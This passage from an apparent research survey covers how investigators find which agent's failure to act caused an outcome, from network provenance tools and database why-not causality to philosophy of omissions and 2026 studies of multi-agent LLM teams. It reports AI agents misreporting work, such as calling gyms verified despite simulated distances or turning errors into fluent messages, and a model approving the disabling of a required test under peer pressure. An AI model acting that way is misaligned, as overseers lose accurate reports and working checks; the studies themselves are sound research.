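The triggers differ only in x, so the failed case should have produced C(1,4,5). Its last value must be z + 1 = 5, which requires z = 4. DiffProv therefore changes B(1,2,3) to B(1,2,4) and leaves the trigger unchanged.

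Trying every combination of changes would take exponential time. DiffProv follows the reference instead, so the number of steps it takes is proportional to the size of the reference's provenance. But it can miss a smaller repair that uses a different rule.

### One vertex instead of hundreds

For the misdirected request, DiffProv returned a single vertex, the faulty flow entry. It did about as well on the other faults that Chen and colleagues set up:

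| Fault | Provenance of failed case | Plain difference | DiffProv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow entry too narrow | 201 | 278 | 1 |
| Conflicting entries from two control programs | 156 | 238 | 1 |
| Expired flow entry | 201 | 74 | 1 |
| Two faulty entries: first round | 156 | 278 | 1 |
| Two faulty entries: second round | 145 | 218 | 1 |
| Changed setting in a word count | 588 | 240 | 1 |
| Faulty new code in a word count | 438 | 216 | 1 |

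The word counts ran on Hadoop MapReduce, which divides large computations among many machines. In the last case, a new version of the code skipped the first word of every line. DiffProv returned a single vertex that identified the new version, but it could not examine the code to find the mistake, so an engineer could still have to search the whole program.

Chen and colleagues also copied the configuration of Stanford University's network, with 16 routers and 757,000 forwarding entries. Besides the faulty entry they wanted to find, they added 20 others and heavy background traffic. DiffProv still returned the right entry, because the other faults had not caused the failure being diagnosed. Most of the network queries took less than a minute. They took about twice as long as with Y!, because DiffProv has to replay the log a second time.

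After finding the faulty entry, the operator still has to decide what it should have been. *Differential Provenance* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2015), an earlier sketch of the method, notes that one reference request is not enough to infer the correct range of addresses.

### Changing the program

Sometimes no case has worked. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Bug Removal for Software-Defined Networks*, describe a backup web server behind switch S3 that never receives the requests meant for it. The operator had copied a rule written for switch S2 and changed the output port, but forgot to change the switch number:

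`FlowTable(@Swi,Hdr,Prt) :- PacketIn(@C,Swi,Hdr), Swi == 2, Hdr == 80, Prt := 2`

When a switch passes a web request to the controller, this rule installs an entry that forwards such requests through port 2. But it does so only on switch 2, and the backup server needs the entry on switch 3.

Meta provenance can trace the missing entry to the code because it stores the code as tuples. In the rule's condition `Swi == 2`, the number 2 is one tuple and the operator `==` is another. Additional rules describe how the programming language evaluates these tuples. A query about why the original rule didn't produce an entry for switch 3 can then find that the condition would have needed the constant 3.

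A repair needs only one rule to work, but all of that rule's conditions must hold at the same time. Wu and colleagues therefore build a separate tree for each possible repair and use a constraint solver to find values that meet all its conditions.

The system ranks the repairs by giving each change a penalty, which is small for changing a constant by one and large for writing a new rule. It then replays recorded traffic through the candidates with the lowest penalties and rejects any that significantly change how much traffic each host receives.

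For the backup server, the method found nine repairs that delivered at least some requests. Seven failed the replay, including one that deleted the condition on the switch number. The two that passed were installing the missing entry by hand and changing the 2 to a 3, which is what most operators would have done.

Wu and colleagues tested five faults, four of them from published networking papers. The method produced 54 candidate repairs, of which 48 fixed the fault. The replay ruled out 34 of those because of side effects, leaving two or three for each fault. Generating the candidates took less than 25 seconds per fault. The method also worked with two other programming languages, although one fault couldn't occur in one of those languages.

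A repair that passes the replay may still be unsafe, since recorded traffic may not include every situation. The test could also reject a correct repair that has to redirect a lot of traffic. The method is unlikely to find repairs that need several new rules or changes in many places. Even a single new rule, such as one that escalates every invoice the company has paid on two different days, would rank low on its list.

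### Agents without readable rules

Differential and meta provenance both require a description of how a system gets from one state to the next. Agents trained by reinforcement learning have no written rules for this. Each follows a policy, learned through trial and reward, that maps its observations to actions.

Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, answer why-not questions about teams of such agents from their behaviour alone. The agents are not language models. They move around a grid, observe only nearby cells and act independently, though some tasks need several agents. In one example, a user asks why agents 2 and 4 don't do task C when only task A is complete. The method finds an answer as follows:

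1. It runs the policies many times and records the order in which each agent completes its tasks.
2. It combines the records from each run into a Hasse diagram, which shows which tasks must have come before which others. The agents have no shared clock, so the order of some tasks remains unknown.
3. It selects the runs in which agents 2 and 4 did task C, and notes which other tasks were complete by then. If the order of a task relative to C is unknown, the method counts it as complete but marks it as uncertain.
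4. It looks for the shortest Boolean formula that is true under the user's conditions and false in the successful cases.

With 1 for a completed task and 0 for an incomplete one, the example could look like this:

| Case | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| The user's conditions | 1 | 0 |
| Agents 2 and 4 do task C | 1 | 1 (uncertain) |

Task A is complete in both rows, so it can't account for the difference. The shortest formula that separates the two rows is "not B". Because B is uncertain, the answer is that task B *may* need to be completed before agents 2 and 4 can do task C.

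The method compares successful runs with the user's description of a failure, and doesn't need a failed run. It therefore doesn't check whether the agents leave C undone under the conditions the user describes. It also doesn't complete B and rerun the policies to see whether C follows. B's position is unknown, so B could have come after C in every run.

The answer also depends on which features someone considers relevant. The running time of the Quine–McCluskey algorithm, which finds the shortest formula, can grow roughly as 3ⁿ for n features, so Boggess and colleagues use domain knowledge to select a few. If they leave out the feature that matters, it can't appear in the answer.

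The method was tested on search and rescue, foraging, warehouse work, and a game in which agents open doors for each other, with up to nine agents and up to 19 tasks. Every explanation took less than a second to generate. For the related question of when agents do a task, the search-and-rescue explanation had 9 certain and 2 uncertain features, compared with 54 from a method that explains each agent separately and merges the results. But the warehouse explanation had no certain features and 153 uncertain ones, so it would have been little help to a user.

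Boggess and colleagues also tested their explanations on 21 people. For the why-not questions, participants saw a map on which robots had failed at a task, along with an explanation, and predicted whether a robot would succeed on a second map. They answered significantly more questions correctly with these explanations than with the merged ones, and the effect was very large (d = 2.96, where 0.8 usually counts as large). However, each person answered only two why-not questions per method, and the merged explanations were a weak baseline because they left out uncertainty and cooperation between agents.

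### When the comparison misleads

This kind of comparison requires a suitable successful case. Chen and colleagues looked for such cases in posts to the Outages mailing list from September to December 2014. Of 64 posts about diagnosing a problem, 45 mentioned at least one. In ten of those, the successful case was in a network run by someone else, so the operator may not have had access to the records. That leaves 35 posts, slightly more than half of the 64.

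Chen and colleagues gave DiffProv ten randomly chosen references to see how it handles unsuitable ones. It rejected all ten and indicated why. A reference similar enough to be accepted is more dangerous, because even if the network correctly treated two packets differently, DiffProv will still propose a change that makes it treat them the same.

DiffProv would explain little about why the company did not escalate invoice 17. Invoice 12, which the company did escalate, could serve as the reference, but the reviewer's flag triggered that escalation, and invoice 17 has no flag to match it with. Starting from the arrival of each invoice would not help either, because the reviewer follows no written rule when flagging invoices.

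Successful and failed cases can also share the same fault. Chen and colleagues assume that whatever the two have in common can't be related to the root cause. Oldenburg and colleagues give a counterexample from their backup system, in which the main server confirms requests before the backups have stored the data. The server does this in every run, but the successful runs happen to lose no messages. Comparing the runs draws attention to the lost messages, which makes resending them look like the fix. But the network could lose the resent messages too, and the server would still have confirmed too early.

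Oldenburg and colleagues also classified 52 real bugs in distributed systems. Of these, 24 were timing errors, which they class as errors of omission. Their repairs for these errors required a specification of correct behaviour as well as a comparison of runs. The other 28 were logic errors. Oldenburg and colleagues expected differential provenance to help with 12 of these, and with some of another 11.

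Researchers have begun to compare language-model agents in the same way. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an analyser that lines up a failed run with successful ones and looks for the first step at which the failed run's action contradicts theirs. In *AgentFixer*, Mulian, Galanti and colleagues (2026) gave a language model pairs of successful and failed runs of the same task by different models. In 12 of 26 pairs, the language model explained the failure better than it did from the failed run alone, and in the other 14 it did about equally well. But only 13 of the 24 tasks had both a success and a failure to compare.

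These comparisons can find a difference, but they don't test whether it mattered. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that the newest language models used as judges flagged mistakes in 8 of 10 and 10 of 10 successful runs, so a flagged step need not be what made a run fail. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that investigators can't tell a cause from something that merely occurred alongside the failure by reading a finished transcript, and need to re-run the case with only the suspected part of its history changed.

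Even a real cause may stand out only because of the case chosen for comparison. *BXRL* (2026), a paper on explaining learned behaviour, draws on the philosopher Peter Lipton to argue that a fact has different explanations depending on what it is contrasted with. Compared with invoice 12, invoice 17 lacks a flag from the reviewer. If the investigator instead compared it with an invoice that reached a human because the intake agent had flagged it, the missing flag would be the intake agent's. The choice of comparison would then determine which of the four silent agents appeared to be at fault.

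## When many could have acted, whose failure to act was a cause?

If the choice of comparison can move the fault from one silent agent to another, an investigator needs a test that considers all four agents at once. Meliou, Gatterbauer and colleagues (2010) offer such a test in *The Complexity of Causality and Responsibility for Query Answers and non-Answers*. They adapted a definition of cause by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl to database queries. When they apply it to a missing row, they call it Why-No causality.

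### Adding the missing flags

The investigator needs the database as it stands and a list of candidates, which are absent tuples that might have been present. For invoice 17, the candidates are the four missing flags. The test for each candidate has two steps:

1. Add the candidate to the database. If the missing answer appears, the candidate is a counterfactual cause, because the answer would have been there if the candidate had been.
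2. If the answer is still missing, look for a contingency set. This is a set of other candidates that doesn't produce the answer by itself, but does so once the tuple under test joins it. If there is one, the tuple is still a cause.

Responsibility measures how much help a cause needs. If the smallest contingency set has k tuples, then:

`responsibility = 1 / (1 + k)`

A tuple that is not a cause has responsibility 0.

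Under the company's rule, any one flag would have sent invoice 17 to a human. Each missing flag therefore needs no help, k is 0, and all four have responsibility 1. Now suppose the rule required flags from two different agents:

`escalate(C) :- flag(A,C), flag(B,C), A ≠ B, not muted(C)`

A flag from the reviewer alone would not have been enough, but flags from both the reviewer and the payments agent would have been. The smallest contingency set therefore has one tuple, so each missing flag has responsibility 1/2. If the payments agent had flagged the invoice, each of the other three missing flags would again have responsibility 1.

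These numbers are not shares of the blame. Four responsibilities of 1 add up to 4, and under the two-flag rule each missing flag has a responsibility of 1/2 whether the company has four agents or forty.

Meliou and colleagues' definition covers only queries without "not". This limit doesn't matter for invoice 17, which nobody muted. For invoice 14, adding flags would never produce an escalation, so none of the missing flags is a cause. That result is right, but the muting doesn't count as the cause under this definition, which allows only for adding tuples.

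An example from *Why so? or Why no?*, by the same researchers, shows how candidates can differ in weight. A table contains the numbers 20, 30 and 100, which add up to 150. The candidates are the missing numbers 10 and 50, and the user asks why the total isn't higher:

| Total the user expected | Responsibility of the missing 10 | Responsibility of the missing 50 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 160 | 1 | 1 |
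| At least 180 | 0 | 1 |
| At least 210 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| At least 220 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, even both numbers together are not enough, so no candidate is a cause of the shortfall. The same would be true at the invoice company if the rule required five flags and only four agents could raise them.

### A ranking with four first places

Responsibility is meant to rank causes, and it can do this well for rows that are present. In Meliou and colleagues' main example, a user looks up the genres of all films by directors named Burton. The user has Tim Burton in mind, who is known for dark fantasy, and is surprised to see musicals in the result. Here the test removes rows instead of adding them. *Sweeney Todd* has responsibility 1/3 because, if two other directors named Burton were removed, the musical genre would depend on that film alone. *Manon Lescaut*, by the lesser-known Humphrey Burton,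 needs four removals, so its responsibility is 1/5. The top-ranked causes are Tim Burton's only musical and three directors who share a surname, from which the user can see that the query mixed up several people.

Responsibility is also easier to compute for missing rows. A missing row needs only one successful derivation to appear, so the smallest contingency set always has fewer tuples than the rule has conditions, however large the database is. An existing row disappears only when all its derivations fail, so its contingency sets can be much larger.

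The calculation is easy, but it doesn't help with invoice 17, where the ranking is a four-way tie. The problem gets worse if the company adds a fifth agent that writes the staff newsletter and happens to have the flagging tool. A flag from this agent would also have brought in a human, so the missing flag is a cause with responsibility 1. With forty such agents, there would be forty causes tied for first place.

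More detail in the rules can break some of the ties. Suppose an agent flags an invoice if it has received the invoice and suspects something:

`flag(A,C) :- received(A,C), suspected(A,C)`

The payments agent had received invoice 17 and lacked only suspicion, so its missing suspicion has responsibility 1. The newsletter agent lacked both the invoice and suspicion, so each of these absences has responsibility 1/2. This ranks agents that had received the invoice above those that hadn't, but any agents that had received it would still be tied.

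The investigator could also leave the newsletter agent off the list of candidates. Meliou and colleagues allow this. They treat the list as given, do not discuss how to compute it, and let the user decide which tuples can count as causes. A later study, *Query-Answer Causality in Databases* (2015), describes finding the causes of missing answers as a fairly simple variation on finding the causes of present ones. That is true of the calculation, but whoever draws up the list has already decided which agents' failure to act could count as a cause.

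### The gardener and the Queen

In a well-known philosophical example of this problem, a gardener fails to water some plants and they die. The plants would have lived if either the gardener or the Queen of England had watered them, yet hardly anyone would call the Queen's failure a cause of their death.

In *Causing and Nothingness*, Beebee (2004) gives the example of Flora, who regularly waters her neighbour's orchids as a favour. She stops, and the orchids die. On the simplest definition, an omission causes an outcome if the outcome would not have occurred had the person acted. This is also the test for a counterfactual cause in a database, and it has the same effect. Flora's omission is a cause, but so are the omissions of all the other neighbours and of people on the other side of the world who have never heard of the orchids.

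We can single out Flora because she usually watered the orchids, which makes her omission abnormal. But Beebee agrees with the legal scholar Jane Stapleton that abnormality doesn't account for every case. If a dog goes blind from an eye disease that its owner ignored, people regard the owner's neglect as a cause even if the owner has always neglected the dog, because they expect owners to look after their pets. Roles can also single someone out. When nobody reaches a cross in front of the opponents' goal, people attribute the defeat to the losing team's striker and not to its goalkeeper, although the goalkeeper could in principle have scored.

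Beebee therefore considers a definition with two conditions. The outcome must depend on the omission, and the omission must be abnormal or violate some moral, legal or other norm. For invoice 17, this would make the reviewer's omission a cause, since the reviewer's job is to compare payments with orders, and exclude the newsletter agent's.

### Can a cause depend on a norm?

Beebee thinks this definition matches how people talk about omissions, but she rejects it as an account of causation because it would make what caused an outcome depend partly on human standards. Two people who disagreed about whether a drug company should have foreseen a side effect would also disagree about whether its failure to warn patients had caused their illness, and no fact about the drug or the patients would settle the matter. What counts as normal can be just as unsettled. If Flora always drops her favours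 after a month, it is unclear whether stopping after thirty days is normal for her.

Beebee also tries a definition without norms, on which an omission counts as a cause only if the person could easily have acted. This would exclude the Queen, but Beebee sees no principled way to decide how easy acting must have been. It would also exclude the worst offenders, since an owner who would never have taken the dog to a vet could not easily have done so. Similarly, a reviewer at the invoice company that never flags anything would not count as a cause.

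Beebee concludes that omissions can explain things but don't cause anything. In her view, the orchids died because Flora didn't water them, and also because the Queen didn't, but only the first explanation is adequate for someone who wants to know whom to blame. She thinks people who deny the second explanation mistakenly treat it as false when it is only unhelpful.

McGrath (2002), in *Causation in Metaphysics and Moral Theory*, gives an example in which Barry promises to water Alice's plant and doesn't, while Carlos, in Australia, has never heard of the plant. She presents a dilemma: either omissions never cause anything, or Carlos's omission was also a cause, along with those of everyone else who didn't water the plant. The philosophers David Lewis and Jonathan Bennett accept that Carlos's omission was a cause and suggest that it is merely inappropriate to mention it. McGrath finds this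 kind of explanation unconvincing because people don't just avoid mentioning Carlos. If asked, Alice would say, and believe, that his omission was not a cause. Anyone who thinks she is wrong has to explain her mistake.

McGrath avoids the dilemma by accepting that causation has a normative component. She argues that the objection loses its force once the kind of normativity is clear. *Absence and Abnormality* restates her later version of the proposal, in which the missing action must also be a normal way to prevent the outcome. Watering one's own plants is a normal way to keep them alive, but having Jeff Bezos come to water them is not. Here, the standard of normality comes partly from how people should care for their property.

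*Cause by Omission and Norm* reports experimental evidence for using norms to select among omissions. But experiments on people's judgements can't settle the dispute, because Beebee grants that those judgements follow norms and denies that they are about causation.

*Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013), by Halpern and Christopher Hitchcock, makes the disagreement easier to state. Their definition ranks possible situations by how normal they are. An omission counts as a cause only if the situation in which the person acts is at least as normal as what actually happened. Different rankings then reproduce the rival views:

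| Ranking | Neighbour who had agreed to water the plants | Other neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Not acting is always more normal than acting | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| Acting is as normal as not acting | Cause | Cause |
| Keeping an agreement is normal, unrequested help is not | Cause | Not a cause |

The first ranking also requires a clear line between acting and not acting. Halpern and Hitchcock doubt that such a line always exists, and ask whether an action hero who survives poison gas by holding her breath has acted or failed to act.

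Halpern's *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) had already added assumptions about what is normal to repair what he called a serious defect in his and Pearl's original definition. Meliou and colleagues' version for databases doesn't rank candidates by normality, so it treats a flag from the reviewer and one from the newsletter agent as equally normal, which corresponds to the second row of the table. An investigator who wants the result in the third row has to supply the norm some other way.

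### Everyone responsible, or nobody

The rules of a decision procedure can also determine how many agents are responsible. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, start from the principle that people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. Under their strict interpretation, an agent is counterfactually responsible for an outcome if, at some point in the procedure, it had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. This kind of responsibility has no degrees, unlike the number Meliou and colleagues use.

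Naumov and Tao give the example of a bill that the US Congress passes and the President vetoes, after which Congress fails to override the veto. The President could have signed the bill and Congress could have overridden the veto, so both are responsible for the bill's failure. Naumov and Tao call this diffusion of responsibility. Their term describes who could have prevented an outcome. Whether agents hold back because others could act is a separate, empirical question.

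The opposite problem is a responsibility gap, in which no single agent is responsible. In *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025), Naumov and Tao describe a nuclear missile launch that requires an order from the President and then two officers turning their keys at the same moment. All three are responsible if the missile is launched, since any of them could have stopped it, but nobody is responsible if it isn't, because none of them could have guaranteed a launch alone.

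Small changes to the escalation rule produce both problems at the invoice company, and a third result as well:

| Rule | Agents that could have guaranteed an escalation | Result for invoice 17 |
|---|---|---|
| One flag is enough and nobody can mute | All four | Diffusion |
| Two flags are necessary and nobody can mute | None | Gap |
| One flag is enough and only the coordinator can mute | The coordinator | One responsible agent |

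The third row shows how much this test can differ from Why-No causality. Nobody muted invoice 17, so all four missing flags still have responsibility 1 in Meliou and colleagues' sense. But Naumov and Tao consider everything the other agents could have done. The reviewer, for example, could have raised a flag but could not have stopped the coordinator from muting it. The coordinator's ability to mute flags therefore clears the other three agents, even though the coordinator never used it.

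The coordinator in that row is what Naumov and Tao call a dictator, because it can bring about either outcome alone. They prove that if agents act in turn and know all earlier choices, any procedure without diffusion must be an "elected dictatorship", in which every possible course of events includes a point where one agent can bring about any of the outcomes. For yes-or-no decisions, a procedure has no gaps exactly when it is an elected dictatorship, even if agents can choose at the same time, provided they know what has happened so far. The result about gaps no longer holds when there is a third possible outcome, such as "maybe".

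A dean who can decide a matter but leaves it to a committee is still a dictator in this sense. The committee votes by secret ballot, so no member can guarantee the result, but the dean could have guaranteed it and is therefore responsible for whatever the committee decides. A coordinator that could escalate or close every case itself would be in the same position if it left the decision to the other agents.

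The order in which agents act also affects who is responsible. In an example from *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025), judges disqualify a dance team of Ann, Bob and Charles because no man and woman on it are wearing the same colour. If the three choose their costumes independently, none of them could have guaranteed a match, so no one is responsible, which is a gap. If Ann chooses first, Bob and Charles could each have matched her, so both are responsible, which is diffusion. If Ann chooses last, only she is responsible. But a fixed order doesn't close every gap, and Jiang and Naumov prove that checking a procedure for gaps or diffusion is computationally hard in general, even when each agent acts only once.

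An agent may also have had a way to prevent the outcome without knowing it. Someone who draws the wrong straw could have drawn the other one, but could not tell them apart. Naumov and Tao therefore hold that, when information is incomplete, an agent is responsible only if it knew which strategy would prevent the outcome. The newsletter agent could have called the flagging tool with the number 17, but if it had never received the invoice, it had no reason to choose that number over any other.

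### Whom did the company expect to act?

To narrow the list from everyone who could have flagged invoice 17 to those who should have, a why-not query needs a record of who was supposed to act, and in which cases. Neither the log nor the escalation rule contains this. The company could supply it as another rule, for example that it expects the reviewer to flag any invoice it has received that was paid on two different days:

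`expected(reviewer,C) :- received(reviewer,C), paid(C,D1), paid(C,D2), D1 ≠ D2`

`lapse(A,C) :- expected(A,C), not flag(A,C)`

If the reviewer had received invoice 17, the query would return only the reviewer. McGrath could read this result as a list of causes, and Beebee could read it as an adequate explanation for a company that wants to know which agent to correct. The company can use the result without deciding between them, but it has to write down its expectations before the incident. If it writes them afterwards, the investigator can make any of the four agents the culprit by choosing the rule.

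The query can also return no agents. If the company had never assigned any agent to look for double payments, none of the four would have lapsed by not flagging one, and the fault would lie in how the company had divided the work. If it had told all four to flag anything suspicious, every agent that had received the invoice would be back on the list, and the investigator would then have to find out what each had noticed about the second payment.

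## What did agents know and do in runs where nobody stopped the failure?

The four agents that never flagged invoice 17 may have had four different reasons. One may never have received any record of the second payment, while another may have read the record and done nothing about it. Several studies from 2026 look for such differences in traces, which are time-ordered records of an agent system's messages, tool calls and outputs.

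### Evidence that nobody used

Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether anything in their 95 failed runs had contradicted the error before the failure became visible. Twenty-nine runs came from Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs a web surfer, a file surfer, a coder and a terminal agent. Fifty-nine came from CaptainAgent, in which a manager assembles a group of experts for each question. The other seven came from a mixed collection.

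In 68 runs, the trace did contain such evidence:

| What the agents did with the evidence | Runs |
|---|---|
| Had it in their input and never mentioned it | 41 |
| Acknowledged it and carried on | 19 |
| Acted on it | 7 |

The published counts leave one run over. It may belong to a further category in the protocol, for evidence that no agent ever saw.

In one of the 19 runs, an agent that was supposed to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. In 32 of the 68 runs, the evidence was already in the trace when the error first appeared.

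An agent, tool or verifier flagged a problem in 29 of the 95 runs. The agent that had made the error or its orchestrator did so in 17 runs, a tool or verifier in nine, and another agent in only three. In 14 other runs, an agent expressed doubt, for instance by writing "please verify", and nobody followed it up.

The agents responded to trouble in 34 runs, mostly by making a new plan or trying again. Four of these responses removed part of the error, but none removed all of it. Typically the new plan changed the next action but kept the mistaken belief behind it, so the agents soon got stuck the same way again.

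The collection contains only failed runs, which helps explain why no response worked. If an agent had spotted an error and fully corrected it, the run would probably have succeeded and been left out. Agents may also flag each other's errors more often in successful runs. The counts therefore describe what happened to the evidence in failed runs, and can't be used to estimate how often agents catch each other's errors.

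The counts also depend on the language model that annotated the traces. Wang and colleagues did not measure whether human annotators would agree with it, and it rated its own confidence as high for only 38 of the runs. They could compare its annotations with existing human labels only for the step at which a run went wrong. The model's choice was within one step of the human label in 59% of cases, although the two definitions of that step differ slightly. This comparison doesn't test whether the model correctly judged what agents had seen or ignored.

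The same model judged which safeguards could have caught each error. An independent judge that reads the evidence the agents left unused could have caught it in 74% of runs, more than any other safeguard. Restoring the agents to their state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 runs, mostly because the fault lay in a plan or instruction that the restored agents would have followed again. These are estimates, since Wang and colleagues didn't run the agents again with any of the safeguards in place.

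### Runs that ended early

Some agents had no chance to report a problem because the run ended first. The harness, which is the software around the model, builds the model's input, runs its tools and ends the run. In Magentic-One, the orchestrator regularly calls the model to update a record of the team's progress. Wang and colleagues noticed that the model provider's content filter sometimes rejected this call, which stopped the orchestrator.

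A text search of all 184 runs in the larger of the two collections found this crash in 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs and none of the 126 CaptainAgent runs. In 25 of the 26, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. This finding doesn't depend on the annotating model.

The orchestrator didn't correct the final answer in those runs because it was no longer running. It may have missed earlier chances, since errors appeared early, at a median of 18% of the way through a run. But the collection's human labelers blamed other agents, mostly the web surfer, for 21 of the 25 failures.

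A language model can also hide a failure by describing it as normal output. *When Errors Become Narratives* studied an assistant whose model sometimes turned an error into a fluent, plausible message to the user. The system had 4,286 unit tests and 827 governance checks, but people found about 70% of the silent failures by looking at its output. The study covers one system with about 40 scheduled jobs, so the share could be quite different elsewhere.

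### Nine agents and a sepsis classifier

Failed team runs can't show whether a single agent would have done better. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked both single agents and teams of nine to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed sepsis case is fatal. The program's safety score is the share of sepsis cases it catches. It is supposed to score at least 95% and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It can't do both on the test set, where 28 of the 100 patients have sepsis. It would have to catch 27 of them, and even if it treated nobody else, the average cost would be $1,445.

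Each team had a project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. The manager divided the program into eight modules and gave one to each coder. The coders couldn't message each other, but they shared a workspace and could all run the finished program. Any of them could have found out how many sepsis cases it missed.

A second task was to build a program that recommends 50 news articles. The most popular articles were mostly misinformation, so the agents had to trade views against accuracy. The table shows how many percentage points lower the teams' average safety scores were than those of single agents:

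| Model | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |

All five are Claude models from Anthropic. Mythos Preview, the most capable of them, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other, so a small gap on one task doesn't mean a team will be safe on another.

### Where responsibility lapsed

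Srinivasan and colleagues suspected that agents could fail to take responsibility for the whole program at two stages. At the discovery stage, agents busy with their own modules may never run the finished program, so they don't find out that it misses sepsis cases. At the action stage, an agent that knows about the problem may leave it to someone else, argue that it doesn't need fixing, or ignore it. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, but unlike Naumov and Tao, they use the term to mean a change in how agents behave.

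Claude Sonnet 4.6 read every agent's transcript and recorded whether anyone had tested the finished program on real data, observed harm to patients, and tried to fix it. It had to support each entry with a quotation. Averaged over the five models, at least one agent discovered harm in 27% of the ordinary team runs on the sepsis task. On the news task the figure was 7%, and no team of Mythos Preview agents discovered any. So in most runs, no agent saw the harm and kept quiet about it, though some programs may have had little harm to discover.

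To find out how far these behaviours account for the gap, Srinivasan and colleagues used a mediation analysis of 1,054 runs. They first estimated how much higher single agents scored than ordinary teams, allowing for differences between models. Then they added testing, discovery and attempted fixes to the calculation, one after another. If the behaviours account for the gap, it should shrink as they are added. The table gives the results in percentage points, for single agents and for four changes to the team:

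| Compared with an ordinary team | Gain in safety | With testing | With discovery | With attempted fix | Share accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 18.4 | 16.8 | 3.9 | 84% |
| Group chat | 12.5 | 10.4 | 9.9 | 3.2 | 74% |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 19.7 | 18.2 | 6.4 | 76% |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 15.3 | 15.4 | 14.4 | 6% |
| Document and lead | 31.8 | 25.5 | 24.2 | 12.0 | 62% |

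The gap shrinks most when attempted fixes are added in the last step. Some of that reduction reflects discovery, because an agent can only try to fix harm it has discovered, so the size of the reduction doesn't show that action matters more than discovery.

The 84% is not a causal estimate. The researchers assigned agents to teams or to work alone at random, but they didn't assign who tested or fixed anything, and something else could have influenced both those behaviours and the score. The annotating model also had access to each run's final score. On the news task, the same three behaviours accounted for only 16% of the gap, and that share was not statistically significant.

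### What brought the teams back

In the most reliable remedy, the project manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole program and put one coder in charge of safety, with permission to change any file. On the sepsis task, this brought teams of every model back to the level of single agents. A safety lead without the document worked for three of the five models and unevenly for the other two. The document seems to work differently, by making coders more cautious within their own modules, since it didn't lead to more testing or discovery.

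Most of the other remedies made no reliable difference. Srinivasan and colleagues tried having agents review each other's work, with and without a focus on safety. They also tried telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole program's safety, and requiring coders to escalate any concern to the manager. The last two didn't close the gap even though the prompts also told coders to test the finished program. If the same holds at the invoice company, telling all four agents to flag anything suspicious would do less than making the reviewer responsible for catching double payments.

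The experiment can't show whether the teams did worse because other agents were present, since a coder in a team also has a narrower task than a single agent. It may leave the rest of the program alone because its instructions cover one module, not because eight other agents could check it. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that keeping to an assigned task can be sensible, because agents that overstep their instructions can also cause harm.

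### Company and agreement

Shehata and Li (2026), in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, varied only what a model was told about other agents. The model had to work out an identifier from three linked facts scattered among log entries, and the prompt also suggested a wrong identifier. In some versions, the prompt added that named auditors, who did not exist, would check the answer and correct any errors. When the prompt named two or more auditors, it also claimed that they had all agreed on the wrong identifier.

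The researchers embedded this puzzle in texts from three benchmarks. With texts from GAIA, a test for general AI assistants, the shares of correct answers were:

| Model | No auditors | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 95% | 59% | 76% | 76% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 96% | 43% | 50% | 53% |

A single auditor with no stated opinion made almost no difference in eight of the nine combinations of model and benchmark. The exception was GPT-5.4 with texts from conversations, where accuracy fell from 98% to 25%. In most cases accuracy dropped only when the prompt claimed that the auditors agreed, and adding more auditors didn't lower it further.

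That looks more like conformity than the bystander effect in the title, people's tendency to help less when others could help instead. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was completely unaffected. It scored about 51% with texts from conversations whatever the prompt said about auditors, so its steady results elsewhere don't just mean the task was too easy.

Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, also found that teammates' agreement influenced a model more than their presence. In their experiment, a teammate asked the model to approve switching off a required software test. Claude Opus 5.5 approved in 22% of runs when its only teammate asked, in 43% to 48% when four, eight or sixteen teammates backed the request, and in only 8% when one teammate asked and fifteen others were neutral.

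The two studies differ on which models give way. In Shehata and Li's experiment, Claude was the only one of the three models to resist. In this test, Claude Opus 5.5 gave way most often, while GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon never did. The models and tasks differ, so neither result necessarily holds for another model from the same company.

Agents that do exchange messages can also suppress a correct answer. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied debates in which three, five or seven agents answered a question, read each other's answers and then revised their own. The group overrode a minority that was right at the start and ended with a wrong answer in 11.4% of debates among three agents and 17.7% among seven. A correct minority prevailed against a wrong majority in 7.9% of debates among three agents and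 2.5% among seven.

But larger teams did not fail significantly more often overall. The agents ran on open-weight models, some of them very small, so stronger models might defend a correct answer better.

### Failing to notice or failing to act

In the 3,211 failed debates that Pitre and colleagues classified, the agents usually had the chance to correct themselves. At least one failure to recover from an error occurred in 94.9% of the debates. In 494, a useful correction or warning appeared and the agents didn't use it, while in only 29 did an agent fail to share relevant information clearly. That last number is low because the software shows every agent's answer to all the others, whereas an agent at the invoice company has to decide to send a message.

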